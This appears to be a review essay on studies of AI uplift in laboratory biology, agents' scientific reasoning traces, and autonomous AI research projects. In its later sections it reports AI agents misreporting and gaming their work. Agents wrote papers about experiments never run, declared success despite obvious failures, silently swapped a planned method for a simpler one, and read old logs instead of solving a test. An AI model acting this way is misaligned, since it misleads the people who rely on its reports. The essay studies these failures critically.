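AI made no detectable difference to the main result (p = 0.76), but only nine people finished the core tasks, and one more success in the AI group would have made the two groups nearly equal. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with AI cutting success to about a quarter or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling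 of the odds.

The secondary results suggest a modest benefit. People with AI succeeded more often in four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was significant across all participants. They finished the easiest core task about six days sooner and were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. The team also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, which gave an estimated 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the effect was positive. They built this model after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis.

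Between the second and eighth weeks, participants who had the AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it grew more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, as one would expect if part of the skill is Collins's ostensive knowledge, which people learn by seeing something done. On the easiest task, the only one with enough successes to check, heavier users of AI did no better than lighter users.

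### The same kind of help with written questions

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on written questions, using models of about the same age. Novices were given eight sets of difficult biology tasks that could all be done at a computer. Ten people without a science background answered the shorter questions, switching between working with and without AI. Another 47, with scientific training and some programming, were each assigned one longer task, with or without AI. Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

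Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to more than 17% with it. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose roughly 3.5-fold. On one set of questions, novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, compared with 22% for experts who had only the internet. Novices with AI outscored the experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which probably made the novices look better by comparison.

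The models alone often did even better. On one set of questions, the best model scored 49%, while novices who could consult several models scored 25%. The novices evidently failed to get, or to trust, the models' best answers. The pattern reversed on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects, where novices with AI scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%.

On one set of tasks, novices did no better with AI, scoring 53% with it and 58% without, a difference too small to mean much. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper for these tasks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI had less to add because participants had to read rather than search. This explanation is plausible but uncertain, because an error in the instructions and some refusals by the models also affected these tasks.

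Bench results did not improve as much as written answers did. The 3.5-fold gain on written questions exceeds 2.6-fold, the upper end of the range that Hong and colleagues consider likely for a typical bench task. The comparison is inexact because the two studies used different people, tasks and measures.

### Written advice or skilled hands

The trial gives some reason to doubt that this gap exists because reading cannot teach people how to use their hands. Hong and colleagues had expected one core task to be hard, because people traditionally learn it from a mentor and it depends on careful technique and a practised eye. It turned out to be the easiest core task, and more than half of the novices managed it without AI or a teacher. Participants struggled more with a task that first required them to work out, at a computer, which of the supplied materials would do the job.

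*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for that task and cast doubt on the impression that handwork was the main obstacle. The original analysis had given that impression by counting 56 of the 77 people with AI as having asked for the right materials, of whom only 12 succeeded. But many of the 56 had asked for several sets of materials, including the right one, so the new analysis looked at what each person had actually used in the last attempt.

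| Where the 77 people with AI ended up | Number |
|---|---|
| Never asked for materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong materials | 27 |
| Used the right materials with the wrong method | 4 |
| Chose correctly but did not succeed at the bench | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 48 people who started the task and failed, 31 had made a choice that guaranteed failure, however skilled they were. Of the 29 who chose correctly, 12 succeeded, which is 41% rather than the 21% implied by the original count. The higher figure may overstate how easy the bench work was, because people who chose well may also have been more careful at the bench. The recount also doesn't show whether the group without AI chose any better. It does show that bad written advice was a large part of the problem, since the transcripts contain consequential mistakes by the models at the step where a text-based assistant should be most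 useful.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly worded questions much better. They expect that a new trial with stronger models could find a larger benefit. This forecast is reasonable, but it is based on the models' advice, not on what novices did with it.

The novices' trouble with materials also fits the claim about methodological detail only loosely, because much of the advice was wrong rather than vague, and the claim is about plans used by competent people. The novices often could not tell a bad answer from a good one, and did not know what to ask to find out. A trained biologist with the same models might have done much better, which would be consistent with the small effect here and with the success that trained researchers report.

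Robots may also take over some of the handwork. In 2025 tests of BioMARS, a robot moved three kinds of growing cells to fresh dishes, and two days later their health did not differ significantly from that of cells handled by people. Hands-on time fell from about an hour to five to eight minutes. Robots also let a system learn from its own results. In BioMARS 2.0, a language model used each round of cultures to choose ten new combinations of growing conditions. The average score, which measured how closely the cultures resembled good ones in photographs, rose from 0.44 in the first round to 0.75 and then 0.92. The size of the gain is uncertain because this was a single run under human supervision, and the scores used only the two of the three plates that agreed best. OpenAI's *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab* describes a similar loop from December 2025, in which GPT-5 improved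 a standard laboratory protocol over several rounds of real experiments.

Both cases suggest that an assistant can work out unwritten details from bench results, as long as a person or machine does the work accurately enough for the results to be meaningful. Interpreting those results is a separate skill. Everyday laboratory data include failed experiments, unclear images and conflicting observations, and OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 routine tasks in November 2026 to test how well agents interpret them.

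To separate the effect of written advice from that of hands-on skill, a trial would need a third group of novices with a complete protocol written by an expert. If they failed as often as the others, skill would be the limit, and better models would help only by teaching it; if they did much better, the problem would be the advice. A fourth group, of trained biologists following the AI's protocols exactly as written, would test the claim about missing detail most directly, since any decision they had to make themselves would be a detail the assistant had left out.

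## Step-by-step records of how AI agents reason

Bench trials measure what happens when people follow an assistant's advice, so they reveal little about how the assistant reached it. An agent may name the right cause of a failed experiment because it ruled out the alternatives, or because it guessed, so *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends checking the answer and the reasoning separately. To test the claim that AI reasoning is shallow, researchers now analyse large numbers of reasoning traces.

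### Turning a trace into a graph

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran AI agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight scientific domains. Four domains were routine workflows with a well-defined route to the answer, such as running a molecular simulation or operating an atomic force microscope. Three required the agent to work out something hidden: the structure of a molecule from its spectra, the ions in a solution, or the layout of an electrical circuit. The eighth, planning how to synthesise a molecule, fell between these two groups.

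The researchers turned a sample of the traces into graphs, which are points joined by arrows. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read each trace and labelled its steps as hypotheses (guesses the agent could later revise), tests (actions that seek new information), evidence (whatever a tool sends back), judgments (interpretations of evidence) or commitments (signs that the agent has settled on an answer without enough support). The model then drew arrows from each hypothesis to the tests that examine it, from each test to the evidence it produced, and from that evidence to the judgments that draw on it. Other arrows mark a contradiction or link a hypothesis to the one that replaces it.

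A program then searches the graphs for fixed patterns. A hypothesis with no arrow to a test counts as an untested claim, and a result that no later step uses counts as ignored evidence.

In one trace, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify a molecule from its NMR spectrum, in which the size of each signal shows how many hydrogen atoms produce it. The agent hypothesized that the molecule was an isopropyl ester, which has a branch with two identical CH₃ groups and therefore six matching hydrogens.

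| What the agent did | Label | Arrow |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed the isopropyl ester | Hypothesis | None to a revised hypothesis |
| Simulated the spectrum of that molecule | Test | To the evidence |
| Received a signal from six hydrogens, where the real spectrum has a signal from three | Evidence | To the judgment |
| Wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester" | Judgment | Contradicts the hypothesis |
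| Submitted the isopropyl ester anyway, on the grounds that simulations can have errors | Commitment and final answer | None that resolves the contradiction |

The excuse was poor because a simulation may misplace a signal slightly, but the number of hydrogens follows directly from the structure. The agent also cited a signal that splits into four lines as key evidence. Four lines indicate three neighbouring hydrogens, but the corresponding hydrogen in an isopropyl group has six neighbours, so its signal splits into seven lines. The program recorded this trace as a contradiction without repair because no arrow led from the refuted hypothesis to a new one.

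### How often agents ignored evidence

The table shows the share of traces that contained each pattern, overall and for each model. GPT-OSS is an OpenAI model that anyone can download.

| Pattern | All traces | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored evidence | 68% | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Made an untested claim | 53% | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| Never revised a hypothesis | 71% | 57% | 78% | 82% |
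| Revised a hypothesis after evidence refuted it | 26% | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Ran several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% | 13% | 2% | 6% |

Agents did well on routine workflows when the instructions were detailed, and the best agents scored almost full marks in molecular simulation. On the broadest versions of the ion and spectrum tasks, no combination of model and scaffold reached 60%. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that current agents can carry out scientific workflows but do not reason scientifically, and that they reason in the same way whatever the task demands.

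The headline figure for ignored evidence is weaker than it looks. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* explains that it comes from 619 annotated runs, not all 25,000, and counts a run if the agent ignored evidence at least once. Long runs offer more chances to do so. If an agent collects n results and leaves each one unused with probability q, independently of the others, the share of runs with at least one unused result is

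$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

With 20 results and q = 0.055, this comes to 68%, so an agent that used nearly 95% of its results could produce the headline figure.

Some of the unused results may also have been trivial. The labelling rules count every message from a tool as evidence, which would include a notice that a file had been saved. This would help explain why agents ignored evidence most often in routine workflows (82% of traces, compared with 60% in domains where agents had to find something hidden), even though they were most successful there. The comparison between models also casts doubt on the measure, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed best and ignored evidence most often. GPT-OSS ignored evidence least often, but it made fewer tool calls than Claude and produced malformed messages in 41% of its traces.

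Missing arrows are another problem, because each one could make a result that the agent used look ignored. The labelling model had instructions to leave out any arrow it was unsure of, and it read each trace in windows of 20 messages, which makes links between distant steps easier to miss. Three experts reviewed the labels on 25 traces and agreed with the model 95.7% of the time, but they were mostly confirming existing labels, which is a poor way to find omissions.

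One of the paper's examples suggests that the labels can miss a revision. GPT-4o was setting up a simulation and mistook a directory for a file. The graph contains no revised hypothesis, so the trace counts as having no revision. But in a later attempt the agent used a file inside that directory, so it seems to have corrected the mistake without stating the correction.

The paper's appendix also opens with different figures. In these, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o both ignored evidence in 88% of traces, and revised after refutation in only 4% and 1% respectively. These figures may be left over from an earlier round of labelling.

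The findings about hypotheses are stronger. Agents made untested claims in 63% of traces from the domains where testing matters most, and the ester example shows a serious fault that labelling doesn't explain. But the stronger model revised refuted hypotheses about three times as often as the weakest, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' view that all three reason similarly. Human chemists' traces on the same tasks would show how much of this is unusual, since even a good chemist orders some measurements that turn out not to matter.

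### Changing the scaffold and lending the agent a better start

Developers often respond to weak reasoning by improving the scaffold. Ríos-García and colleagues compared a scaffold that asked the model to write down its thoughts between actions with one that only let it call tools. They then fitted a statistical model to predict which runs would succeed. The language model's reasoning ability, measured with separate questions, accounted for 41.4% of the variation that the statistical model explained, and the choice of scaffold accounted for 1.5%.

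This is good evidence that the choice between these two scaffolds hardly matters, but both were too simple to tell us much about scaffolds in general. Neither had a planning stage, a separate checker or a long-term memory. When a record outgrew the space available to the model, the software shortened earlier messages, including tool results, to 100 characters, which could make an agent overlook evidence. In the BioMARS tests, the same model produced a failing protocol without the scaffold's checkers and a full one with them.

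The researchers also gave agents part of a trace from an earlier run, with its tool calls and results, and let them continue from there. In routine workflows, the first one or two steps of a successful run were enough to raise the success rate. In spectrum analysis, ion identification and synthesis planning, agents improved only when they received all but the last one or two steps of a successful trace.

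Ríos-García and colleagues take this as a sign that the weakness lies in the underlying model, but it may have a simpler explanation. The early steps of a spectrum problem are mostly requests for data that any agent would make, while the later steps contain the interpretation, so an agent that receives nearly the whole trace has most of the answer. Under both explanations, agents have difficulty interpreting results, not collecting them, but the experiment cannot show which part of interpretation goes wrong.

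The researchers also stress that agents were unreliable over repeated attempts. In spectrum analysis and ion identification, the chance that every attempt succeeded fell below 5% within four to six attempts. Most of this drop comes from multiplying probabilities, since an agent that succeeds half the time has only about a 3% chance (0.5⁵) of succeeding five times in a row. The drop matters to anyone who wants to leave an agent unattended, but it is not a separate flaw in reasoning.

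### Repairing a system without finding the fault

To find out where interpretation fails, researchers need to know what each possible experiment would have shown. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) makes this possible by using invented organisms. Each is a simulated network of 20 genes that raise or lower one another's activity, with three outside signals and three measurable characteristics. The names are made up, so a model cannot look anything up. The researchers plant one fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity, and let the agent run up to 31 experiments in which it can raise, lower or block a gene, or switch on a signal. The agent must then name the fault before it can propose a repair.

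| System | Organisms repaired | Faults correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 35% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 90% | 20% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 90% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65% | 25% |
| GPT-5.1 | 40% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 7.5% |
| Simple program that blocks each gene once | 70% | 10% |

The figures come from 20 organisms of medium difficulty. Every model repaired more organisms than it diagnosed, because a fault can have several workable repairs. If a stuck gene overactivates a second gene, blocking the second gene may bring the organism back to normal, and an agent can easily conclude that the second gene was at fault. The simple program in the last row repaired more organisms than three of the seven language models, so a successful repair is poor evidence of understanding.

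Gogleva and colleagues then looked for the cause of the wrong diagnoses in 420 sessions on 60 organisms. Stopping too early did not explain them, since a model that ran more experiments than usual was no more likely to be right (26% against 29%). Lack of evidence did not explain most of them either, since the available experiments could identify the fault in 53 of the 60 organisms. For 43 organisms, at least one experiment could separate the true fault from a rival explanation that fitted the first observations. In 91% of the sessions on these organisms, the agent ran such an experiment before giving its diagnosis, yet it named the right fault only 30% of the time. One agent tested its favoured gene in three ways, and all three results pointed to a different fault. It ran 14 more experiments, still blamed the favoured gene, and then repaired the organism successfully.

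The researchers next asked all seven models to read the record of one real session for each of the 43 organisms, with varying amounts of help.

| What the models received | Correct answers, from the worst model to the best |
|---|---|
| The record, two possible causes, and the result that each cause predicts for every experiment | 88% to 100% |
| The record and the two possible causes | 51% to 74% |
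| The record alone | 37% to 77% |
| No record (the model ran its own investigation) | 9% to 58% |

The models could find the decisive result in a long record and draw the right conclusion from it, provided that somebody told them what each cause predicted. When they had to derive the predictions themselves, the worst was no better than a coin toss between the two causes. Bayes' rule shows why this step is essential. For two causes A and B and an experimental result e,

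$$\frac{P(A \mid e)}{P(B \mid e)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(e \mid A)}{P(e \mid B)}$$

The last fraction compares how likely the result is under each cause. Someone who cannot work out what A and B predict cannot calculate it, so even a decisive result gives them no reason to change their mind. An agent that seems to ignore evidence in a trace may likewise have read the result without being able to tell which hypothesis it supported.

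The models also found patterns in noise. When two causes predicted almost the same result, the models recognised only 30% to 53% of the time that the experiment could not distinguish between them. Otherwise, they usually picked the cause whose prediction was slightly closer to the result.

Agents that both raised and lowered the activity of the faulty gene identified the fault in 71% of sessions, compared with 4% for those that changed it in only one direction. Testing in both directions may help because a gene already stuck at high activity should hardly respond to a further increase, while a healthy one should. But an agent that already suspects the right gene is also more likely to test it thoroughly, so the benefit of testing both ways is plausible but unproven.

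The organisms are artificial, and Gogleva and colleagues do not claim that the failure rates apply to real biology. The reading test also limited each model to a single reply of at most 1,024 tokens, perhaps 750 words, which leaves little room to work out how two faults would spread through a network across 20 or so experiments. A biologist would probably write a small simulation for this, and an agent with time and a programming tool might do the same. The models tested are also older than the strongest ones of late 2026.

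### Turning hypotheses into experiments

*Beyond Accuracy* (Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller, 2026) studied the same step in chemistry with ten models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. A simulated reaction follows one of 20 known mechanisms, and the agent has five experiments to help identify which one. For each experiment, it chooses the starting amounts of substrate, product and catalyst. Software then fits all 20 mechanisms to the data and reports how well each one fits. Because the software does the fitting, the final accuracy reflects how informative the agent's choices were.

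Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 beat two standard methods, one that spreads experiments evenly over the possible conditions and one that uses earlier results to choose the next condition. The other seven models did no better than the stronger of these methods.

AI judges scored the traces on four steps: updating beliefs based on how well each mechanism fit the data, identifying how the remaining mechanisms differ, designing an experiment to separate them, and predicting what each mechanism would do in it. Nearly all the models updated their beliefs well, but the software had made this easier by comparing the mechanisms with the data. The models differed most in designing experiments and making predictions, and those that did these well were also more accurate. The rank correlations with accuracy were 0.92 for experiment design and 0.74 for prediction, but they are based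 on only ten models.

Two traces on the same reaction illustrate the difference. Both agents narrowed the choice to the same few mechanisms, some of which require the catalyst to become active first. One agent proposed running the reaction with very little substrate, because a rival mechanism needs a second substrate molecule and should slow or stall under those conditions. The other proposed adding product, which had little to do with the difference it had identified between the mechanisms, and predicted only that the product "might" affect one of them.

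This supports Gogleva and colleagues' view that prediction is the hard part, but here the strongest models did well on all four steps. Shallow reasoning in this narrow sense is therefore a weakness of particular models, not of language models in general. The task was easier in one respect because the agents received a complete list of possible mechanisms. In *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models a wider range of data-analysis tasks. They similarly found that more advanced models were better at picking out the relevant variables but still struggled to choose a suitable method and draw valid conclusions.

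### Experiments in reconstructed laboratories

*TwinLab-Bench* (Wan and Zhu, 2026) gives AI agents 52 problems that real laboratories had faced, with no list of possible answers. For each problem, the agent receives the laboratory's notebooks, data and provisional conclusions up to a certain point, and requests experiments in ordinary language within a fixed budget. A second AI agent supplies the results by looking up what the laboratory recorded or, for nearby conditions, by running programs fitted to its data. An AI judge then compares the first agent's report with what the laboratory later found.

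Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest in November 2026, with 45.0 out of 100. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 40.2, GPT-6.1 Sol 31.7 and GPT-6 Astra 30.7, and the lowest score was 5.4. A report scores zero if it misses full marks on any essential point, so 45.0 means roughly that Fable 5.2 did well on nearly half of the tasks and scored zero on the rest. A route taken from the laboratories' own records scored 97.8, but it was based on hindsight and does not show what a human scientist would score from the same starting notes.

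Wan and Zhu classified the 16 runs in which Opus 5.5 scored zero on tasks that needed experiments.

| Main error | Runs |
|---|---|
| Accepted an explanation without testing it | 7 |
| Chose a procedure on weak early evidence | 4 |
| Used up a scarce material too soon | 1 |
| Misread the results or reported them wrongly | 4 |

In one task, a measurement of sugar in oysters came out about 30% too low. Opus 5.5 suspected the pipettes but ruled them out after checking them with water. It never tested the transfer of one microlitre of sample, which delivered only about 70% of the intended amount, although that test would have taken few resources. Larger budgets seldom helped failed runs. Only 8 of the 21 had used at least 90% of their budget, and doubling it led to success in just 2 of those 8.

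Ríos-García and colleagues reported that older models accepted hypotheses without testing them. This is still the most common cause of experimental failure in a leading model of late 2026. In the newer failures, the missing test led to a wrong answer, whereas an untested claim in the earlier traces might have done no harm.

The agent's plans only partly predicted its results. Opus 5.5 wrote a plan before each run, and Wan and Zhu compared it with the key decisions in the task. Decisions the plan stated in full earned 87% of their marks, and those it did not mention still earned 62%, because the agent worked out many details once results arrived. In 9 of the 11 cases where it stated the right decision and still lost marks, it followed its plan but then misread the results or reported them badly. Graders who see only a plan, as in the ratings of research proposals, would miss both the later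 improvement and these mistakes.

### Worlds with invented laws

Agents in TwinLab-Bench could use what they knew about real science. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes tests in which that knowledge helps little, because the laws of each virtual world differ from those on Earth. The five worlds cover chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships, and each has about five hidden rules. ARIA's system, Albert, divides the work among several agents. One explores first, another proposes hypotheses and experiments, a third chooses which to pursue, and a fourth carries out the work.

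GPT-5.5 found all five rules of the chemistry world, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the causal world, Gemini 3.5 Flash found every relationship and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five rules in ecology, physics or genetics. Scores had risen sharply over the six months before June 2026. The models had not read these rules anywhere, so the results count against the argument that language models can only recombine what they have read.

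However, the scoring makes the models look better than they are. ARIA ran each model three times per world and kept the best run. A model that solves a world 40% of the time would have a 78% chance (1 − 0.6³) of solving it at least once in three attempts. ARIA also didn't deduct marks for wrong rules, so an agent that proposed ten rules, five of them false, could score as well as one that proposed only the five true ones, even though a scientist would need to know which five were true.

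ARIA also tested scaffolds on a separate problem in which the agent mixes 40 compounds to make the best material at the lowest experimental cost. It ran each arrangement 50 times, with or without the ability to write code and with or without a memory of useful strategies. Neither addition automatically helped much, and code sometimes led to long debugging loops. This result, obtained with newer models and more elaborate tools, supports Ríos-García and colleagues' finding, though only on one kind of task. In early runs, agents tried to read old logs that were within reach instead of rediscovering the rules, which is a problem for anyone who designs such tests.

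### Poor reasoning and right answers

Whether a poor trace matters depends partly on what else checks the result. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested models of the GPT-5 generation on 1,125 questions from 43 research situations, then on eight whole projects that used many of the same skills. The best scores on the questions were 60% to 75% in each of four sciences, compared with 86% for GPT-5 on the general science test GPQA. GPT-5 correctly answered 85% of the questions on planning molecular synthesis but only 23% of those on working out structures from NMR spectra.

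Performance on the questions did not always predict performance on the projects. On the questions, no model was good at predicting the properties of transition-metal complexes (molecules built around a metal atom). Yet in the project, GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the complex with the greatest polarisability (how easily its electrons shift in an electric field) among 1.37 million candidates, using fewer than 100 suggestions. In synthesis, models that answered the questions well produced many invalid routes in the project and did not beat older specialised software.

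Song and colleagues attribute the success partly to serendipity, but the project's design also helps to explain it. Software calculated the polarisability of each suggestion and passed the best ones on to the next round, so a model needed only a rough sense of which direction to try. An agent can succeed despite poor reasoning when something else tests each idea quickly and correctly. Formal proofs are an extreme case, because a proof that a computer has verified is correct however untidily an agent found it. By contrast, one invalid step ruins a synthesis route, and an early mistake in a week-long project may go unnoticed until a lot of later work depends on it.

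*ClawTrack* (2026), which covers general tasks and not only science, reports a correlation of 0.466 between the quality of an agent's steps and its success, so differences in quality accounted for about 22% of the variation in success. One agent earned a perfect score after eight turns of irrelevant searches. Another worked well at first, then submitted an answer it had not checked and failed.

A better reasoning trace does not guarantee a better choice of experiment. Kuroki and colleagues explicitly instructed nine models to work through the four steps of reasoning. Every model's average score for prediction rose, but accuracy in choosing experiments changed by between −5.5 and +4.5 percentage points, and none of these changes was statistically significant. A developer who trained models on trace scores alone could end up with agents that write better reasoning without choosing better experiments.

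Traces may also be a poor record of how a model reached its answer. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, whose work Science News describes, points out that models trained on nonsensical reasoning steps can still give right answers. Researchers can avoid this problem by changing the evidence and checking whether the agent's conclusion changes, because this tests what the agent does, not how it explains itself. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) argues for such tests because good individual steps do not show that an agent would respond to different evidence.

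Wan and Zhu ran such a test with Opus 5.5. They kept the notes given to the agent word for word but changed the true cause of the problem, so the same experiments now gave different results. In 8 of the 10 cases that allowed a verdict, the agent's conclusion followed the new cause. In another, the agent got only the direction right, and in the last, its conclusion fit the new cause but the agent had not verified it. Wan and Zhu left out an eleventh case because the agent never ran an experiment that touched the part they had changed.

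## Whole research projects carried out by AI agents

In TwinLab-Bench, a laboratory had already posed each problem and found its answer. An agent that carries out a whole project starts with only a question, or sometimes without one. It has to decide what evidence would settle the question, work for hours or days, notice when an approach has failed, and write a paper that other people can use. Nearly all the tests so far have been in computing, where an agent can run its own experiments.

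### Three ways to judge a finished project

| Method | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic score | A program measures the result, such as the error rate of a model that the agent trained. | Whether the question mattered, whether the idea was new, and anything that no single number captures |
| Blind peer review | Conference reviewers read the paper without knowing whether a person or an AI wrote it. | Faults that show only in the code or data, and failed papers that the developer never mentions |
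| Grading by people who have answered the same question | The authors of an unpublished study grade an agent's attempt at their question. | Good answers unlike their own, and patterns that appear only over many projects |

Automatic scoring is objective and easy to run and repeat. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) lists several scores from early 2025, when agents beat human experts on short time budgets and lost to them on long ones. But a score doesn't show how an agent earned it. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), Li, Yang and colleagues ran seven models on 36 machine-learning and programming tasks. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored almost the same, 0.663 and 0.652 out of 1, but GPT-5.5 was better at turning ideas into working code, while Gemini was better at recovering when a change made things worse.

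Peer review can handle open-ended work, but its decisions are inconsistent. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review were repeated. Papers are also easy to generate, so a developer can submit many and report only the acceptances.

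Reviewers who see only the text may also fail to detect fabricated research. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (2026) cites a study called BadScientist, in which agents wrote papers about experiments that nobody had run. AI review systems accepted up to 82% of these papers.

### AI-written papers under review

The AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana AI and several universities, proposes ideas, runs experiments in code and writes the paper. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) describe submitting three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. They picked the most promising outputs at each stage but did not edit the papers. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions were AI-written, but not which ones. One paper scored 6, 7 and 6, high enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it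 as agreed beforehand. The other two did not score high enough.

This acceptance was a first for a fully AI-generated paper, but it is weak evidence of skill. The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, so three average papers would have had a 97% chance of at least one acceptance (1 − 0.3³). Yamada and colleagues thought that one of the papers was good enough for a workshop and none was good enough for the main conference, which accepted 32%.

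They also built an automated reviewer and used it to show that newer models write better papers. Its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to accepted and rejected papers, was about 66%, the same as for human reviewers. But it accepted 52% of the 2025 papers that the conference had rejected, compared with a 17% rate for this kind of error among human reviewers in the NeurIPS experiment. The upward trend in paper quality may still be real, but the automated reviewer used to measure it is lenient.

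*Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes an October 2025 conference where AI agents were both the main authors and the reviewers, and people then assessed the top submissions. The conference accepted 48 of 314 papers, according to Science News' *A conference just tested AI agents’ ability to do science*. The astrophysicist Risa Wechsler, who reviewed for it, found the papers technically correct but "neither interesting nor important". The economist Min Min Fong, who had used AI to study towing fees in San Francisco, said the AI kept giving the wrong date for a rule change. Yet one of the three prize-winning papers began with an idea ChatGPT proposed.

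Another accepted paper came from the four projects in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*. Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra passed four ideas through a chain of agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Claude models writing the code. Three of the projects failed. In one, a training run had completed only 1% of its steps when it hit a time limit, and the coding agent swapped the planned method for a simpler, standard one. Trehan and Chopra found six kinds of failure:

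- falling back on habits from the training data
- drifting towards easier implementations
- losing track of earlier decisions
- declaring success despite obvious failures
- knowing too little about the field
- designing weak experiments

The fourth project, about detecting attempts to get round a model's safety training, had a negative result. One of the three AI reviewers found no significant weakness in the paper, but the human reviewer noted that it mostly compared the method with simple alternatives. People had stopped most of the failed experiments and helped to edit the paper, so the projects were less autonomous than they sound.

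To address selective reporting, Fujimura (2026) published five consecutive runs in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*. In each run, GPT-6.1 Sol chose its own question within a broad area and did the work on a laptop. Claude Opus 5.5 then recomputed each study from its records and found problems of interpretation, which the research agent fixed. AI reviewers from two other model families rated the final papers at or near workshop level. Fujimura discloses deciding to count the pilot run only after seeing three of the later results. The bigger limitation is that the external reviewers were AI models that read only the papers.

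### Shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues wanted a test that was open-ended but didn't depend on hurried reviewers. In their "shadow evaluation," an agent receives the central question of a finished but unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade the agent's answer as if it were a conference submission. The agent cannot find the answer online, and the graders have spent months on the question.

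The team ran two of these evaluations in the summer of 2026, using papers submitted to NeurIPS. One was about how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how far people can control them. The other was about finding a way to detect when new data no longer resemble the data given to a prediction model that works on tables. The best-known model of this kind is TabPFN.

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. Each had six days, $3,000 of model credits, GPUs for experiments and full web access. It could get reviews from a subagent that saw only the finished paper and from three outside AI reviewing tools. The researchers intervened three times. They fixed a software bug, added the sixth day after the agents had submitted drafts that their own reviewer rejected, and asked for more readable text.

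| Criterion | Personas paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

The agents did all the engineering without help. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired broken GPU environments and produced full manuscripts. Nine of the 11 collaborators who had made a prediction about this had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The graders also praised the literature reviews and recognised the agents' first hypotheses as close to their own early ideas, but both projects went wrong after that.

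Kirgis and colleagues identify five failures. The agents misjudged what a publishable paper needs. They tested their ideas on small, mostly synthetic or hand-picked datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. In the TabPFN project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found none that worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap".

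The agents also responded to criticism unimaginatively, mostly by narrowing their claims or adding caveats. Their own reviewer raised many of the faults that the human graders later found, and it never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds. A third failure was that the agents never started over. The TabPFN agent discarded six approaches within 14 hours, then spent the more than 100 hours it had left on a paper arguing for the negative result.

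The agents also managed their resources badly. Both finished with more than half of their model credits unspent, and the Personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. They also drifted from their instructions. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

If the argument about unpublished failures is right, agents should be worse at judging when to stop than at the rest of the work. These errors are consistent with that, since the agents dropped their ambitious ideas too early and held on to weak ones for days, while the engineering went smoothly. The cause could still be something else, and Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the agents lacked creativity, judgement or the ability to abandon a line of thought.

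To check whether the scaffold was to blame, the team repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent improved on the earlier run by finding a real dataset with a natural shift. But it used up its $3,000 budget in just over two days, spending most of it on trying out hypotheses and leaving only a few hundred dollars for writing. Its experiments were again too small, and its AI reviewer rejected the drafts.
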